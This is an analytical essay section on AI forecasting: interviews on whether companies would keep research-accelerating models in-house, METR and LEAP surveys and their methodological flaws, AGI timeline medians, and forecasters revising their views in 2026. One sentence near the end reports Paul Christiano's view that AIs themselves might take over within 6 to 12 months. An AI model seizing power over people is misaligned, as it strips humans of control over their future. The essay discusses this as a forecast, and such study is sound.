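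### Reasons for keeping a model in-house

The interviews are most useful on a question that matters directly to rivals, which is whether a company would release an AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Participants gave reasons on both sides:

| Expected decision | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in-house | A release would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep in-house | Chips are scarce, and the company needs them for its own research | 10 |
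| Keep in-house | Others could copy the model or use it irresponsibly | 6 |
| Release | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Release | Governments might intervene | 7 |
| Release | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Release | Customers know of valuable uses that the company doesn't | 4 |
| Release | The company could not keep its advantage secret anyway | 3 |

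Scarce chips could lead a company to keep its best AI from rivals even if it had no wish to beat them, because using the chips internally might be more profitable. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, selling access would be as valuable as using the model internally only if customers paid ten times the cost of the computing.

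A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need growing revenue to do it. Another participant said a company could have both secrecy and revenue by training a large model, keeping it private, and selling cheaper models distilled from it. Customers and rivals would then have useful tools, but not the ones the leader uses for its own research.

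Field and colleagues give two different figures for how many participants expected secrecy. According to their abstract, 17 of the 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" by companies or governments. In the results, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 had mixed views, for instance that the outcome would vary by company.

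Field and colleagues do not reconcile the figures, but the two statements differ in meaning. Someone who expects companies to sell weak versions and keep the strongest could agree that models will be "increasingly reserved" for internal use and still belong in the mixed group. Counting the 6 people in that group with the 10 gives 16, which could explain nearly all of the difference. The method may also have contributed. Field read the transcripts and developed the themes alone, but the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each transcript for the count of 20. A safer summary is that 10 people expected companies to withhold these models, 4 expected them not to, and many of the others expected something in between.

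The abstract also lists concentrated power among the most frequent concerns, though it came up in only 6 interviews. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would make every other risk from AI worse, and 17 that society would not adapt in time. One former company researcher feared a "winner-take-all" race in which the first to automate research gained permanent control over the future of AI development, which is close to Bostrom's claim. The three participants in the last row of the table held roughly the opposite view, pointing out that employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries.

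None of the 14 prepared questions was about one project's lead over another. The counts therefore include only people who brought up the subject unprompted, and more might have expressed the fear if asked.

### Forecasts with hypothetical test results

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, then again assuming AI had passed various tests of research ability.

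The pilot measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines the effects of more computing and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing as an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

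| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled when they assumed that AI could do month-long projects, while the experts' hardly changed. The experts may already have expected AI to reach that level, or they may have doubted that it would be enough. Both groups thought they would learn little from success on day-long research tasks, since many of them expected AI to master those by 2027. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

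The threshold is demanding because the last two-year period that could count began at the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast as that average to meet the threshold. METR later found a doubled pace at Anthropic, but this does not show how close the world is to the threshold, because METR measured a different quantity against a different baseline.

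Even if algorithmic progress became three times as fast, the gap between projects would widen only moderately. A three-month lead would make the leader's software about 3.8 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with 1.6 times at the pace Ho and colleagues estimate. A rival could still make up for much of that difference with more chips.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration meant that AI would reach human level and then transform energy use. The superforecasters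 were divided on whether AI would reach human level, and they doubted that it would transform energy use because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

These are also reasons to doubt that a leader could quickly turn better AI into power over its rivals, though none of the four events involves one project defeating another. The sample is too small to support precise figures. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

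### A panel that judges its own forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It plans to question them every month for three years and score their forecasts.

One of its first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the chance that it would happen. Two critics pointed out in late 2025 that such an answer is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55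 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p* and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The share they expect is:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

An answer of 23 per cent then means that *p* is about 16 per cent. If the forecaster trusts the panel less, and expects 80 and 20 per cent, the same answer means that *p* is only 5 per cent. The answer equals *p* only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. In the first example, someone who gave the most likely share, instead of an average over both possibilities, would answer 10 per cent for any *p* below one half.

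The institute corrected its report, which now describes 23 per cent as the expected share of panelists. It defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote would give it a result to score forecasts against. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't help anyone recover the probabilities. At least one superforecaster on the panel misread the question, and others may have too, so nobody can tell which answers are shares and which are probabilities.

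The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and there was no option for less progress. A member of the LEAP team replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people interpret a scenario that differently, those who choose the same answer may have very different expectations.

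### Medians of 2050 and 2047

In spring 2026 the panel gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), published in June in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This time the institute did ask for probabilities. AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved.
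- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The milestone is reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert's forecast is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median date was 2047.

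The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, and an even chance only in about 2057. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's answers.)

The definition has a clear advantage over ESPAI's because it fixes the human standard at 2025, so the target does not move as people get better tools. But the system has to be commercially available, so a leading project could reach this level, keep its AI for its own use and pull further ahead without meeting the milestone. Like HLMI, the milestone also requires far more abilities than AI research uses.

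The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has gradually raised its expectations of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Meanwhile, AI has progressed faster than panelists expected. In the spring round, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the round had closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of up to 3.1 hours.

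### Erdil and Patel in November 2026

Individual forecasters have moved much further than the panel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

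Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain the feedback loop. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, over the next three years, AIs will make ten years of progress in about six months by finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. This is consistent with the estimates of *r*, which are above or below 1 depending on how much the research needs additional chips.

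A short lead would give the largest advantage in Erdil's scenario. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times today's pace, so a three-month lead would contain five years of progress. If efficiency grew sixfold with each year of progress, the leader's software would be nearly 8,000 (6^5) times as efficient as the follower's, provided the pace held for the full three months and the follower learned nothing from the leader. Someone who accepts Erdil's figures thus has reason to doubt that any leader will get so far ahead by 2029, but not to dismiss the possibility.

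Patel changed his mind in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and he was struck by how fast AI had improved at mathematics. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he says that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that a model has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both have many easy discoveries left for an extremely persistent researcher.

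The comparison is weakest where research needs experiments, because a computer can check a formal proof far more cheaply than a company can test a new training method. The same essay describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He does not claim that they can do most jobs.

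Even the sceptic in this debate expects faster progress than the LEAP experts did. Erdil's median for full automation is ten years earlier than their median for AGI, even though theirs covers only non-physical work and assumes that AGI arrives this century. Some of the difference may be because the panel answered before that autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their forecasts after that report. One was Paul Christiano, who in 2014 had doubted that a small team could outcompete the world. He now thinks AIs themselves might take over within 6 to 12 months, in which case no company or state would be the winner.

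These revisions share a cause, so they are not independent evidence. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, many of the new forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He suspects that some people are overreacting after failing to change their minds earlier.

### Who took part and what they were asked

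Interviews can reveal reasons that no one thought to put in a questionnaire. ESPAI's published percentages don't show, for example, that a company might withhold its best model simply because its own research is the most profitable use of its chips. Unlike a single round of interviews, a panel can show whether people change their minds and whose forecasts come true. But its organisers need questions that someone can eventually score, which is why LEAP asked about votes instead of probabilities.

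The samples also include different kinds of people. Field and colleagues looked for researchers who had engaged with automated AI research, and more than a quarter of their participants worked at leading AI companies. LEAP's organisers looked for prominent experts in several fields. Policy specialists were its largest group at the start, and only about 6 per cent of the experts worked for the five leading companies it lists. LEAP's "median expert" is therefore not a typical AI researcher, and very few of its members can have seen companies' unreleased models.

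The published highlights of LEAP's rounds on AI research, timelines and risk do not include a forecast of one developer's lead over another. In the round on AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about benchmarks, hiring, data centres and company valuations. One question touched on concentrated economic power, and the median expert gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. Such companies would concentrate great wealth among a few people, but they could still be rivals. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, all of which could happen with or without a dominant project.

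*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46 per cent of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to remain with a few actors in 2035. The other 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the first group assumes that progress will keep requiring more data and computing, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI smaller and cheaper.

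The answers are about how many actors can build such AI, not how far ahead the leader is. Two companies three months apart would count as "a few actors", and so would two superpowers if one had a decisive lead over the other. The 46 per cent may therefore include both people who expect several rivals to remain close and people who expect one of them to win.
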